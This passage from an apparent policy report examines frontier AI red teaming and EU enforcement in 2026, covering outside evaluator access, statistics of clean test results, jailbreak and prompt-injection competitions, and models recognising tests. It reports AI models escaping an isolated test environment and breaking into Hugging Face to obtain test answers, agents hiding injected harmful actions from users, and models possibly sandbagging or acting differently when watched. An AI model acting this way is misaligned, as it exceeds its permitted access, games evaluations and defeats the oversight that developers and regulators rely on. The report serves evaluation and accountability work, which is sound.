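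### Shorter accounts from Google and xAI

Google has disclosed less about outside testing. Its framework commits it to involving external parties "where required or appropriate", and the Code now requires signatories to do so for most systemic risks of a new model. After the release of Gemini 3, the AI commentator Mowshowitz criticised the company for not naming its external testers. Naming them would let the testers confirm the basic facts, even if they needed more time for a detailed report.

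Google's test areas also differ slightly from the Code's. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers weapons, cybersecurity, manipulation and machine-learning research, but takes only an exploratory approach to misalignment, meaning a model that pursues aims its developer didn't intend. The Code puts loss of control on the same level as weapons and cyber offence.

FutureSearch (2026) reports that Google lists its thresholds for automating and accelerating machine-learning research as "not reached" for the newer Gemini 4 Argon. That verdict alone doesn't show how close the model came to reaching them.

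In its model card for Grok 4.20, xAI (2026) reports that unnamed third-party evaluators tested an early version, focusing on catastrophic risk. The company's own jailbreak test of the underlying model used single-message attacks, and Grok refused almost all harmful requests in chat. Real attackers can continue the conversation, so the result covers only single-message attacks, which are the easiest to run in bulk.

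### Government testers

AISI got a different result with GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model released before Astra. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's expert red teamers found a universal jailbreak that produced prohibited content for every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in longer tasks where the model used tools. This is more informative than a refusal rate because a developer's standard test set measures how often known attacks work, while AISI's experts kept changing their approach until one worked.

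Testers broke OpenAI's safeguards and not Anthropic's, but this doesn't show that Anthropic's were better. The two teams may have differed in how much time they had, what help they got from the developer and how many requests they thought a "universal" jailbreak must cover. OpenAI had also written the list of malicious requests, so the test covered only what the company considered misuse.

AISI separately measured how well GPT-5.5 could attack simulated networks. The model failed to complete a simulation of an industrial control system, which no other model had completed by then either. The institute warned that its simulations didn't yet include all the defences of real networks. GPT-5.5's failure offers little reassurance now, because models much better at hacking have followed.

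Developers decide whether government testers see a model before release, at least where no law requires it. In September 2025, Anthropic said it had given government researchers access to its systems at several stages, including non-public configurations and internal security information, and that their findings had led it to change its defences. But eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the company withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from AISI before release and gave access only to selected US organisations. AISI can still find problems after release, but too late for its findings to change the safeguards before anybody uses the model.

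### METR's check of Anthropic's risk report

The most detailed outside check of 2026 concerned whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This matters for systemic risk because Recital 110 includes models that help train their successors among its examples, and because faster progress leaves less time to test each model.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) presents an argument as well as test results. On misalignment, it makes eight main claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It also lists reasons the assessment could be wrong, such as that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Claude, the model family being assessed, reviewed the assessment, and the report includes that review.

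METR, the nonprofit evaluator, examined a different part, on automated research. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data. The work lasted eleven weeks, nearly three times the 20 business days that the Code gives as an example of an evaluation's length.

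METR also saw the private version of the risk report and scores for unreleased models. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that Anthropic could decline requests and that METR neither asked for nor received access to try those models itself. Without that access, METR was checking whether Anthropic's conclusions followed from Anthropic's data rather than red teaming the models, and it had limited means of finding errors in the data.

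The main disagreement was over one sentence. In public, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it said its central estimate, just below two, was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The gap of 0.03 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate. The public wording wasn't false, but it sounded more definite than the company's own analysis, which put the factor very close to two.

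METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These findings are compatible because an early warning has to come while the risk is still low. The disagreement was about whether the models had crossed the threshold.

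In a companion study of the situation in October, most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The benchmark evidence came from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests into one score. That score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

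Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure was only 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR also thought AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, though Anthropic's staff didn't agree on this.

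The public can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this confidential information "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could say where a redaction mattered and publish a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but it couldn't reveal the redacted content. It acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement more than it would have liked. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check.

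Earlier assessments had disclosed more. In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot study of the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might escape control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions it identifies, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Perhaps the November study covered information more valuable to competitors. If so, outside checks will be least transparent where they concern how quickly a company is advancing.

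The review also came late for anyone who wanted to act on it, appearing on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date of the models it covered. If METR is right that the pace of progress has doubled, about as much progress happened in those 16 weeks as in 32 weeks of the earlier period.

### Independence and access

Developers have a strong case for doing much of the testing themselves. They have the model first, know how they trained it and can change it when a test goes badly. OpenAI's own evaluations led to the pause in Astra's development. Anthropic disclosed the contractor problem itself, and Mowshowitz (2026) praised it in *Anthropic Risk Report* for revealing alarming information when it didn't have to. An outside red team with a month of access would probably not have found 133 million unfiltered exchanges.

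But a developer also gains from a good result, and METR's reviews show how that can matter even when no one is hiding a dangerous model. Besides the sentence about a factor of two, another example is Anthropic's February risk report, which relied partly on a staff survey about the company's models. In a May review, METR (2026) criticised the survey's small sample and wording, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low because of other evidence, including its own evaluations, but would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

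Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside from an audit. METR also has too few people, and Anthropic can end its access at any time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors.

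The criticism of METR's limited powers is stronger than the criticism of its judgement. METR has twice published findings that Anthropic is unlikely to have welcomed, which suggests that friendships didn't decide the result. Still, both reviews accepted Anthropic's conclusion that catastrophic risk was low, so nobody yet knows what would happen if METR found that a model was too dangerous to release. METR could publish that finding, subject to redactions, but it couldn't stop the release.

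The terms of access have improved. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version, and the company could veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. A veto can still distort the record, because the public sees only the reviews that the company did not block.

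Under the arrangement announced on 15 October, six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment and can use many of the same internal tools as its own risk team. Anthropic cannot veto METR's risk analysis, according to the Japanese journalist 春夏冬 in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company can still require redactions of some sensitive findings.

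Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) accepts that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. The last condition is awkward for a team that needs Anthropic's offices, computers and permission to do its work. More distance would leave it knowing less. Access isn't sufficient either, as Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, pointed out to TechCrunch. Evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat. (Anthropic is in early talks with Hugging Face about working as an evaluator too.)

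In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that the remedy is to publish evidence rather than verdicts. Cotra's aim is for outside scientists to have to trust only that evaluators aren't lying, not that they made every difficult judgement correctly. Published evidence also makes it easier to recognise an evaluator who is too friendly or not very good. The November study fell well short of that aim because of Anthropic's redactions, not METR's choice.

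Anthropic has a reasonable argument for some of this secrecy. Details of how to speed up AI research could help competitors, and a faster race might itself be dangerous. But the argument is much weaker against showing the evidence to a regulator that must protect trade secrets than against publishing it. The European AI Office could ask to see what Anthropic removed from the public version, and METR, which already gives the Office technical assistance, could help interpret it.

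## Experiments on the reliability of red teaming

A regulator with every unredacted document would still have to judge how much the tests could prove. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists. *Comparison requires valid measurement*, a Microsoft Research paper by Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), calls this an "existence proof". A failed attack proves much less, but developers rely on failed attacks when they argue that a model's safeguards are good enough, so researchers have started to measure how strong that evidence is.

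### How much a clean result rules out

Suppose every request has the same unknown chance p of getting a harmful answer, and no request affects another. The chance that n requests in a row all get harmless answers is (1 − p)^n. A tester who has seen n clean results can then ask how large p could be before such a run of luck became implausible. By convention, that means a chance of 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

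Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If a model gives no harmful answers in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 clean trials the limit is 0.1%. If users then send a million similar requests, the result is consistent with anywhere from zero to about 1,000 harmful answers. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take three million clean trials.

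Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied this reasoning to eight widely used sets of test prompts. AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, so a perfect result leaves an upper limit of 0.57%, or one in 174, on the failure rate. The largest of the eight has 2,100 prompts, which lowers the limit to 0.14%. Kaur also calculated how often a model with a known failure rate would pass with no failures.

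| True failure rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

The top row is a good argument for benchmarks. If a model gives a harmful answer once in a hundred requests, 299 prompts are enough to cut the chance of missing the problem to 5%, and seven of the eight sets are nearly that large or larger. But for a failure that occurs once in 10,000 requests, a tester should expect a clean result on AdvBench whether or not the model has the problem. Kaur doesn't claim to know which row applies to models giving help with weapons, because the true rates are largely unmeasured.

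Kaur compared prompts from AdvBench and another benchmark with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts were about three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, so the result doesn't show that the benchmark prompts differ from real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare the benchmark prompts with.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) partly addresses the problem that a test includes far fewer queries than a model receives in use. The researchers estimated how likely each query was to produce a harmful answer, rather than recording only whether it did. The highest of these probabilities rises predictably as the number of queries grows, and the researchers used that pattern to forecast failures at up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested.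 A developer could use such a forecast to fix a rare failure before millions of people use the model. But the forecast extrapolates from the kinds of query in the test, so it doesn't cover new kinds of attack.

### Attackers who adapt

The rule of three fails if the trials aren't independent. Test authors often write many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. A standard correction divides the number of trials, n, by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten prompts in each family and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9. The 3,000 clean trials then count as about 1,580 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 0.1% to about 0.19%. Kaur treats this correction as a rough approximation, but ignoring the correlation clearly makes the upper limit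 too low.

A skilled human tester's attempts are much less independent, because the tester uses each refusal to choose the next attempt. If the tester's basic idea is wrong, a hundred attempts may all fail for the same reason, while someone with a better idea may succeed on the third. Kaur therefore counts the whole campaign as one trial. A second trial starts over with a different tester who hasn't seen the first one's results.

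Red teams have very small samples when testers are counted rather than attempts. If five testers work separately and all fail, the exact formula gives a 95% upper limit of 45% on the chance that another tester of the same kind would succeed. A developer who instead counted a hundred attempts from each tester would get a limit of 3/500, or 0.6%.

A single campaign can still be strong evidence if the testers are good at telling safe models from unsafe ones. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a red team would break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails to break a model, that result is nine times as likely for an acceptable model as for an unsafe one. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide equally strong evidence that a model's failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. But if the team would also break 85% of acceptable models, its failure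 to break a model is only 1.5 times as likely for an acceptable model as for an unsafe one, and the test is nearly worthless despite the team's high success rate.

A developer can test its red team by giving the team a model known to have a particular weakness and measuring how often the team finds it. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the result. Measuring how often the team breaks an acceptable model is harder, because someone must first establish that the model is acceptable.

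### When the choice of red team changes the result

An experiment in *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues, December 2024) shows how much red-teaming results can depend on which model attacks. It used DeepMind's 2022 method of having one language model attack another. The original attacker was a private model with 280 billion parameters, so anyone repeating the test has to pick a different one.

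The researchers tried seven attackers. Each wrote 1,000 question templates with a gap for the name of a group, which the researchers filled with "women". They put the questions to four small chatbots and measured how often the answers exceeded a toxicity threshold. This gave 28 success rates, one for each pair of attacker and chatbot.

Llama3-8B looked the least fair of the four chatbots across the whole set of attackers, but the fairest when Mistral-7B was the attacker. A developer who chose Mistral-7B, a reasonable choice at the time, would have ranked the worst model first and could still have truthfully reported that it had tested all four adversarially.

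The ranking changed again when the researchers put up to five ordinary exchanges about school maths or health before the hostile question. For this experiment, they used two attackers and a different protected group. Gemma-2-2B looked more discriminatory than the larger Gemma-2-9B when the question came alone, but consistently less so within a conversation. Most customers use chatbots for conversations, so the single-question test would have wrongly favoured Gemma-2-9B.

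Toxicity is also only one measure of discrimination. In another experiment, the researchers had five models summarise 250 invented CVs, each in four copies that differed only in the applicant's name and email address. A standard quality score was almost equal across the four ethnic groups the names suggested. But when another AI model played a hiring manager and read the summaries written by Llama-2-7B, it selected white applicants at a rate about 5% higher than Black or Hispanic applicants. This simulation can't show what would happen in a real company, but it shows that groups with equal scores on one measure can have unequal outcomes on another.

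The experiments show that a red-team result can depend on the method as well as the model. They can't show which current model is fairest, because the models tested were small and are now old. Zollo and colleagues recommend using several red teams together and publishing the code, prompts and attacking models, so that others can check whether the ranking stays the same when the method changes.

### What counts as success

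Chouldechova and colleagues extend this argument to attack success rates, the figures developers most often quote from red teaming. They re-examined a comparison in which one attack method scored 89% and another 31%. The first method made 392 attempts at each harmful request and needed only one to succeed, while the second made a single attempt. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries, so the two percentages measured different things.

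The team then tested the effect on an old Llama 2 model with 160 requests. With 50 tries at each request, the success rate was 83%, compared with 31% in an earlier study that allowed a single try. The settings and judging differed somewhat between the studies, but much of the gap comes from changing what counts as one success.

The judge can distort the figures too. Human reviewers can't read hundreds of thousands of answers, so testers usually have another AI model judge which attacks succeeded. Suppose half the attacks on each of two systems succeed, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from both. On the first system, it detects 90% of the real successes but wrongly flags 30% of the harmless answers, so the measured success rate is 60%. On the second, it detects 76% and wrongly flags 16%, which gives 46%. The second system looks considerably safer only because the judge makes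 different mistakes on it.

Some test sets also include requests that aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten prompts in one set's category for forbidden political activities and found that only one clearly asked for something OpenAI's policy prohibited. A model that answered the other nine would look dangerous even though it had done little or nothing wrong.

Success rates are still useful when a developer compares two versions of its own model, provided it keeps the requests, the number of tries and the judge the same, and checks that the judge is equally accurate on both. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) adds that a rate from one session may not recur in the next, and suggests averaging over repeated runs. The comparison between OpenAI's refusal rates for GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor could meet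 these conditions, but comparing either rate with one that another company obtained from its own test set would not.

### Human and automated attackers

Automation makes tests easy to repeat, but automated and human testers perform differently on the same tasks. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on 30 security challenges involving language models. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. Automation did best on tasks that called for systematic searching. On some challenges that needed creative reasoning, people who succeeded by hand were about five times as fast as automated approaches.

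The study didn't assign people to a method, so the users who automated their attacks may simply have been better attackers. They made up only 5.2% of users, fewer than 90 people. The study also compared how often each approach succeeded, not whether both find the same weaknesses. If they find different ones, a developer that replaces its human testers with a program could get a higher success rate and still miss problems the testers used to catch. Mulla and colleagues recommend having people develop strategies and then using programs to carry them out thoroughly.

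### Large public competitions

Unlike most company tests, competitions draw hundreds of attackers whom the developer didn't choose. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025 and was sponsored by AISI and leading developers. It covered 22 frontier models, including several not yet on the market.

A later competition focused on indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models in 41 simulated scenarios. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, also gave the user no sign of it in its final answer.

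Participants broke every model. They succeeded 8,648 times, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models weren't reliably harder to break. Some attack strategies worked in 21 of the 41 situations and on models from several developers, so a weakness found in one company's model can be a warning to other developers.

A small test could easily have missed the problem in the most robust model. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, a hundred attempts would all fail about 61% of the time. The competition averaged about 21,000 attempts per model, which at the same rate would produce roughly a hundred successful attacks. Successes also rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the contest, and participants showed no sign of running out of weaknesses to find.

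The percentages depend on how the organisers counted. Participants could try an attack, look at the response and decide whether to submit it for judging. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions. A few skilled participants also influenced the results disproportionately, and people could adapt an attack that had worked on one model to another. The attempts were therefore far from independent, and the rates describe this group of attackers under these rules.

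The set-up helped participants by showing them the conversation before the point of attack, which real attackers often can't see, but limited them by giving them only one turn to succeed. The organisers also switched off extended reasoning in most of the models to make the comparison fairer, so some agents may behave differently when customers use them. Dziemian and colleagues describe the results as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, not a forecast of how often attacks occur. The bound also depends on the participants' skill, since better attackers might have succeeded more often.

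The competition has since become a regular event, with rounds in the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, and then in April, June, July and August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). New scenarios and attackers in each round make it harder for developers to train a model to pass a particular test. Unless some scenarios stay the same, they also make it harder to tell whether a lower attack success rate in August is due to better models or more difficult scenarios.

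### How hard the testers try

Red teaming depends on knowing what a model could do if its safeguards failed, and experiments on elicitation show that evaluators can badly underestimate this. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that tests could not yet rule out a given harmful capability. One reason is that testers usually limit how long a model can work on a task. An AI agent uses tokens as it reasons, runs tools and corrects its mistakes, and a test that stops too early records a failure when the agent might have succeeded with more time.

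AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the token limit from one million to ten million per task improved scores by about 25% on two software benchmarks. In cybersecurity, AISI measured how long a task a model could complete 80% of the time, defining a task's length as the time a skilled person would need. For the leading models, this rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million.

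The token limit also affected how fast AI seemed to be improving. Over the previous year, the trend in cyber capabilities was about 60% steeper at the higher limit, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens. A developer that kept the same modest limit for every release would therefore miss more of the model's capabilities each time.

The additional effort need not cost much. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an attempt with up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when AISI raised the limit from 10 million tokens to 50 million. As an illustration, AISI writes that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. Such a change would move the model out of the company's lowest risk tier in the invented ransomware example used earlier to explain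 the Code. Criminals could easily afford $60, so a company that stopped at 2 million tokens would have trouble meeting the Code's requirement to match what attackers could achieve.

Other work supports this result, at least for attacks on computer systems. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks and found substantial gains in several fields. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models in two simulated networks. Each doubling of the computation budget improved performance by roughly the same amount, and the researchers saw no plateau.

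But more computation doesn't always help. AISI found no gain on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, and suggests that extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports negligible gains from much larger budgets for one unnamed model on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that larger budgets did help on Cybench, but not consistently on a set of defensive security tasks, where Claude Opus 4.8 got the best score with about a tenth of the tokens DeepSeek's models used.

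A practical approach is to test a model at several token budgets and publish the score at each. If scores level off, a larger budget probably won't change the conclusion, although better tools might. If scores are still rising at the largest budget, the final score is only a lower limit on what the model can do. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that if a claim about a model's capabilities doesn't say how testers elicited them, it is a claim about the test configuration rather than the model.

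### Models that recognise tests

A model can also behave differently because it recognises the test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. Each model was given 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, and classified each one as a test or real use.

The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on AUROC, which measures how well they separated tests from real conversations (0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation). Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.89, which means it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation about 89% of the time. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than the company's older ones, so the problem of models recognizing tests may grow.

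Like the fairness tests, the measurement was sensitive to how it was set up. Questions that brought out one model's ability to recognise tests could work barely better than chance on another. The choice of model that produced the real-use transcripts accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores and could change the ranking. Li and colleagues corrected for both effects, and few other researchers have tested their own method this thoroughly.

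A model that recognises a test when asked may not notice one unprompted, and even if it does, it may not act on it. The evidence on whether recognising a test changes behaviour is mixed. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which altering the internal signals linked to test recognition changed the models' safety-related behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises contrary findings. Knecht and colleagues found that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they stated that they were being tested. Nayan and colleagues found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

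When a model recognises that it is being tested, the result can be biased in either direction. The model might behave better than it otherwise would, or worse because it infers that its actions will have no real consequences. It might also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills. Recognition is a particular problem for tests of whether a model would pursue its own aims, and at least one outside evaluator has declined to give a verdict on a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

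Tests of safeguards against misuse are probably less distorted by models behaving differently when they detect a test. A real attacker's messages can look just as artificial as a red teamer's, so a model that becomes more careful when a request looks like a test may also be more careful with real attackers. This argument is plausible but isn't based on an experiment. Testers could check it by repeating some attacks in settings that closely resemble ordinary use.

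### The system around the model

Even better tests of a model can miss failures that originate outside it. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue that AI developers have narrowed red teaming from challenging a plan's assumptions to looking for flaws in a finished model. Majumdar and colleagues want red teams to examine seven stages of a system's life, from the decision to build it to its retirement. Early on, a team would ask whether AI is needed and who could misuse the system. Later, it would examine how the model interacts with other software, its users and the organisation that runs it.

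Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, make a similar argument from computer security. Attackers look for the weakest link, whether it is the AI model or the ordinary software around it. In a review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on traditional cyber red teaming, none of the AI papers reported scanning a system for conventional weaknesses, and none of the cyber papers reported attacking an AI component.

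Components that are safe on their own can be unsafe together. A system can also be safer than the model inside it, which gives developers a way to use a model they can't make completely robust. If an email assistant needs a person's approval before it sends money, a hidden instruction that the model follows won't be enough to empty an account. Red teamers who tested only the model would record a failure, while those who tested the whole system might record a successful defence.

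The criticism applies to Anthropic's unfiltered contractor chats, and it shows a limit of Article 55, which requires providers to test the model. But system testing can't replace model testing in a law about general-purpose models, because one model may end up in thousands of products and its developer can't test them all.

Even a test of the whole system doesn't show what happens when people use it for months. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining red teaming with field testing. Red teamers would identify how a system can fail, and field tests would show how often it fails in regular use and what people do as a result. This would be especially useful for bias and manipulation, where the harm builds up over many ordinary conversations.

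### "Security theater" and what testing achieves

Critics also accuse companies of "security theater", meaning precautions that look reassuring but do little to improve safety. Majumdar and colleagues warn that red teaming becomes "a performative exercise" if an organisation has no process for turning findings into improvements. The organisation has to record each problem, decide how urgent it is, fix it and check that the fix hasn't caused another.

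Published reports often give readers too little information to judge how reliable the red teaming was. In a preliminary review of nine documents from frontier developers, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both failures and trials. None of the documents reported how closely the trials were related. Even a precise figure can be ambiguous. Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2 gave four failures in 328 prompts, which implies a failure rate between 0.33% and 3.09%. But the company sampled five answers to each prompt and didn't report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful. Readers could estimate how many prompts were a problem, but not how often a user would get a harmful answer.

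Kaur proposes a standard form that would record the attack method, what counted as a trial, the number of failures and the claim the result supports. Developers already have most of this information, so completing the form would take them little effort. It would let the AI Office distinguish a serious test from a weak one even when neither produced a successful attack.

Some red teaming leads to repairs, such as OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-4o's speech feature and the changes Anthropic says it made after government testing, so it is unfair to call those tests theater. The 2025 competition included unreleased models, which gave their developers a chance to respond before customers were exposed. After the prompt-injection competition, Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models, and the British and American government institutes the full data.

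Giving developers the attacks is only the first step in fixing a model. Sinha and colleagues point out that many known weaknesses in AI models have no complete fix, whereas engineers can often correct ordinary software faults with a small change to the code. A developer may be able to block the reported attacks and make new ones harder without removing the underlying weakness, and regression tests wouldn't show whether it remained.

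A fresh set of attackers gives a fairer result. Suppose ten separate teams test a model with the same time and access, and seven of them break it. The developer changes the model, ten new teams test it under the same conditions, and only one breaks it. If the changes had made no difference, an improvement at least that large would occur by chance only about 1% of the time, so the developer would have good evidence that they worked. It would have much weaker evidence that the model was now safe, because with one success in ten tests, the 95% upper confidence limit on the chance that the next team breaks it is still about 39%.

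## What incidents and enforcement have shown since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand the evidence behind a provider's tests and to test models itself. It had urgent questions from the start, because that summer OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that their models had broken into real-world systems during testing.

### The AI Office's powers

The European Commission acts through the AI Office under four articles, which Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, sets out.

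| Article | What the Commission can do | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | Several requests since 24 August |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, itself or through outside experts, and demand access to it | None announced |
| 93 | Order a provider to meet its duties, reduce risks, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None announced |
| 101 | Fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None announced |

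The two limits on fines are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A provider with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million, hundreds of times the maximum penalty per violation under California's SB 53.

Before ordering anything under Article 93, the Commission normally holds a structured dialogue with the provider. The provider can offer commitments, which the Commission can then make binding. The Commission can order a provider to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation under Article 92 has raised serious concerns, so a news report or an incident alone isn't enough. A recall, the most drastic measure, would achieve little once people have downloaded the model's parameters.

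Providers can also be fined for how they respond to the AI Office. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, points out that refusing a request for information, giving a false, incomplete or misleading answer, and denying access to a model are separate offences. A formal answer about red teaming is somewhat better evidence than the same statement in a system card, because the company risks a fine if it misleads the regulator.

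### The requests so far

The AI Office sent its first requests, titled "Simple request for information", on 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, reports that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or an AI from stealing a model, how much access they give external evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations and how they monitor models after release.

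The question about external evaluators matters for red teaming because the Code of Practice requires "adequate" access without specifying what access each test needs. If the AI Office compares the answers, it could get closer to a standard for adequate access.

More than 30 companies received questions about copyright, so that figure doesn't indicate how many frontier developers the Office was examining for systemic risk. Virkkunen also said some providers had received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them. In mid-September, the Commission still hadn't said whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients.

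Both companies have since received requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) summarises that report, which The Next Web had not independently verified. The two companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient. Virkkunen told the scientific panel on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. One question was whether the providers run their models in environments the models can't break out of.

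In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more. Uuk summarises the questions:

- how many incidents there had been
- where the EU was affected
- how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response
- whether new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor, as some reports suggest

Developers often monitor an AI agent by reading the reasoning it writes before it acts. A monitor that worked on the previous model may miss more on a newer one if the newer model writes down less of its reasoning, or if its written reasoning reflects its behaviour less accurately.

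If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send another request and then impose a fine, according to Euractiv. It doesn't appear to have done so with any company. When Uuk described the November questions, 18 weeks had passed since OpenAI's first public account of the Hugging Face incident, and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra and its successor in the meantime.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

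In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model, which it never intended to release, could find and exploit software weaknesses (OpenAI, 2026). To measure the most they could do, it had made them less likely to refuse and switched off the classifiers that block dangerous cyber activity when customers use its models. The two models got out of the isolated test environment, reached the internet and inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. They then broke into Hugging Face's systems to get the answers.

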